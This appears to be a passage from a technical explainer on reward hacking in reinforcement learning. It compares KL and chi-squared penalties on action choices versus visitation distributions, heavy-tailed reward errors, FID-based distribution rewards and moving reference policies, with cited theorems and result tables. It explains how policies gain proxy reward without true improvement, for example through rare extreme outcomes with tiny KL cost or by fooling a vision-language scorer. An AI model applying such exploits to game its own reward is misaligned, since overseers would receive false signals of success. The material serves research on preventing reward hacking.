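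A KL penalty limits how much reward the agent can gain, but *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* points out that the penalty limits earned and hacked reward alike. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty produced more proxy reward at the same distance from the reference but no more true reward, so stopping early would have done as well.

### Penalising visits instead of actions

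The usual penalty for language models compares the policy's choices with the reference policy's in each situation the policy reaches. For a chatbot that writes one answer and stops, this is equivalent to comparing the distributions of answers, but for a robot, small differences in choices can add up.

Suppose the nut starts on the peg, and at each step the reference policy has a 0.1 percent chance of lifting it off and holding it in front of the peg permanently. With γ = 0.99, the nut is on the peg for 91 percent of the discounted time. If training raises the chance to 1 percent per step, that share falls to 50 percent. The KL divergence between the two policies' action choices, averaged over the robot's time, is only 0.007, while the divergence between their visitation distributions is 0.55.

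In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulation of diabetes treatment in which the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, for any f-divergence between action choices and any increasing function of it used as the penalty, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true return than the reference policy.

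They therefore penalise the distance between visitation distributions, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(p‖p₀) = Σ p (p / p₀ − 1).

KL divergence weights each outcome by the natural logarithm of p / p₀, the ratio of the agent's probability to the reference policy's, while chi-squared divergence uses p / p₀ − 1. If the agent does something a hundred times as often as the reference policy, the KL weight is 4.6 and the chi-squared weight is 99.

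Their theorem uses the correlation ρ between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, which also appears in their definition of reward hacking. If σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy, then

true gain / σ ≥ (1 / ρ) × [proxy gain / σ′ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the reference policy. The proof splits the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder, and the square root limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the remainder. An agent that maximises the expression in brackets can't do worse than the reference policy, because staying with that policy already gives zero.

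In the nut example, ρ is 0.75, and the best distribution under this objective is 71 percent A and 29 percent B. The theorem guarantees a true return of at least 0.56. The actual return is 0.71, which is higher than with a KL penalty of any strength. The agent still spends more time at B than the reference policy does, because the VLM overrates B.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the environments they had used for their definition. To estimate p / p₀, they trained a discriminator alongside the policy, as GAIL does. The table shows the median true return (higher is better) over five training runs. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

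| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL between action choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared between action choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL between visitation distributions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
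| Chi-squared between visitation distributions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

For glucose, penalising visits worked much better than penalising actions, which brought no improvement over the reference policy. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less, except in the tomato environment. In the pandemic simulation, every penalised policy did far worse than a policy trained on the true reward. The table also somewhat overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because it shows each one at its best strength, which a designer without the true reward would have to guess. The theorem suggests a value, but computing it requires knowing ρ.

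The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits. If the reference robot never gets the nut on the peg, the theorem doesn't cover a robot that does. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, but the bound can't rise above zero, so an agent maximising it would have no incentive to adopt the better policy.

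### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail if the reward is occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The paper models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, policies can earn these high proxy rewards without doing the task any better than the reference policy.

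The construction makes extreme outcomes slightly more common. To raise its average reward by about 10 using an outcome with reward x, the agent must produce that outcome with probability 10 / x. The table shows the resulting KL divergence if the outcome's reference probability is 1 / x³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−x) (a light tail).

| Reward x | Probability needed | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
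|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, more extreme exploits incur a smaller divergence penalty. The uniqueness proof also fails, because Z is infinite and the target t doesn't exist. Kwa and colleagues note that these low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

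A chi-squared penalty is much harder to evade this way. In the last two rows of the table, the heavy-tailed exploit would have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a Rényi divergence, which is closely connected to chi-squared, also limits how far the average reward can rise.

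Heavy tails are probably not the main problem for VLM rewards. Cosine similarities, yes-or-no answers and grades from 1 to 5 all have a maximum, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Unbounded scores, such as RoboCLIP's dot product, are a greater concern.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for text, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for high-scoring inputs to one of the models, and the best they found was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search all possible texts, so a more extreme exploit could exist.

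Light-tailed errors don't make a reward safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true reward if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit. They expect real errors to depend on the true reward. In the nut example, B has the largest error because the picture hides its failure.

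### Rewarding a whole set of images

The penalties so far leave the reward for each outcome unchanged. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, instead score a whole set of generated images by how closely it resembles a set of real ones. They use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure for image generators. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and covariances of those features between the two sets. With a single feature, it would be

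(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

A generator that produced the same typical picture every time would match the average but have no spread, so it would score badly. An ordinary scorer, which rates one picture at a time, could give every copy full marks.

FID usually requires about 50,000 images, and a single score for that many gives the generator little information about which ones were good. Li and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 5,000 generated images and replace 50 of them with new images of the same classes. They then compute the FID between the updated pool and 5,000 real images, and give each new image the negative of that FID as its reward. They regenerate the pool with the current generator every ten training steps.

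Training an image generator called SiT this way for 450 steps lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77 (lower is better). Training the same generator on ImageReward, which scores single images, had raised its FID to 34.26 by the time the reward levelled off. The pictures also lost variety and acquired strange rainbow patterns.

The FID comparison favours the method that trained on FID, but a similar distance based on DINOv2 features also fell, from 230 to 165, so the generator had not merely exploited Inception. Of two measures of variety, recall fell slightly from 0.753 to 0.726 and coverage rose from 0.870 to 0.895. FID worsened after step 450, reaching 6.04 at step 500, which Li and colleagues attribute to the generator adapting to the shorter denoising schedule used in training. They don't report human ratings.

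A second experiment did not change the generator's training and used the reward only to choose how to average eight saved versions of the generator. This lowered the smallest EDM2 generator's FID from 3.74 to 3.52 and a larger one's from 2.57 to 2.52. The gains are small, but the baseline already used weights from an extensive search. Adjusting only eight numbers also leaves far less room for exploiting the reward than training the generator does.

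This is distribution matching with real images as the target, and Li and colleagues used no KL penalty. FID can be zero for two different distributions, so the solution isn't guaranteed to be unique. For example, a feature that is always −1 or +1, equally often, has the same mean and standard deviation as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator could in principle exploit this by achieving a low FID without matching the real distribution. The method also needs thousands of real examples, and Li and colleagues leave extending it to written prompts for future work.

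### What a reward adds to imitation

An agent that matches a demonstrator perfectly also reproduces the demonstrator's failures. Adding a reward can help the agent do better, and a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution limits the damage if the reward is wrong. Suppose the reference is the demonstrator's distribution, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The table shows the true return under the original VLM reward, which scores B at 0.9, and under an improved one, which scores B at 0.2.

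| Objective | B scored at 0.9 | B scored at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 1 |

Even the flawed reward helps a little under a strong penalty, because it correctly gives a low score to leaving the nut on the table. A weaker penalty helps only if the reward also scores B correctly, and the designer may not know whether it does. The glucose experiment showed such a gain in practice, with the best penalised policy closing most of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. Combining FAIL's adversarial matching with HPSv3 likewise improved prompt following over HPSv3 alone.

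Staying close to the reference is less attractive when the reference is poor. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that when two pictures have equal rewards, one that is much rarer in the reference stays much rarer at the optimum, however good it is. Their method for image generators therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the generator being trained.

Moving the reference also weakens its protection. In the nut example with the reference (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the optimum at β = 0.1 has 47 percent B. If each optimum becomes the reference for the next round, every round multiplies the target by exp(r / 0.1) again. After five rounds, the result has 98 percent B, the same as one round at β = 0.02 from the original reference, even though each round stayed close to its own reference.

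He and colleagues use a separate safeguard against hacking, applying the KL penalty only to pictures that the main scorer ranks unusually high compared with two other scorers, about 10 percent of each batch. This prevented reward hacking in their experiments. The method relies on the scorers making different mistakes, but several VLMs that receive the same camera image might all wrongly accept a nut held in front of the peg.
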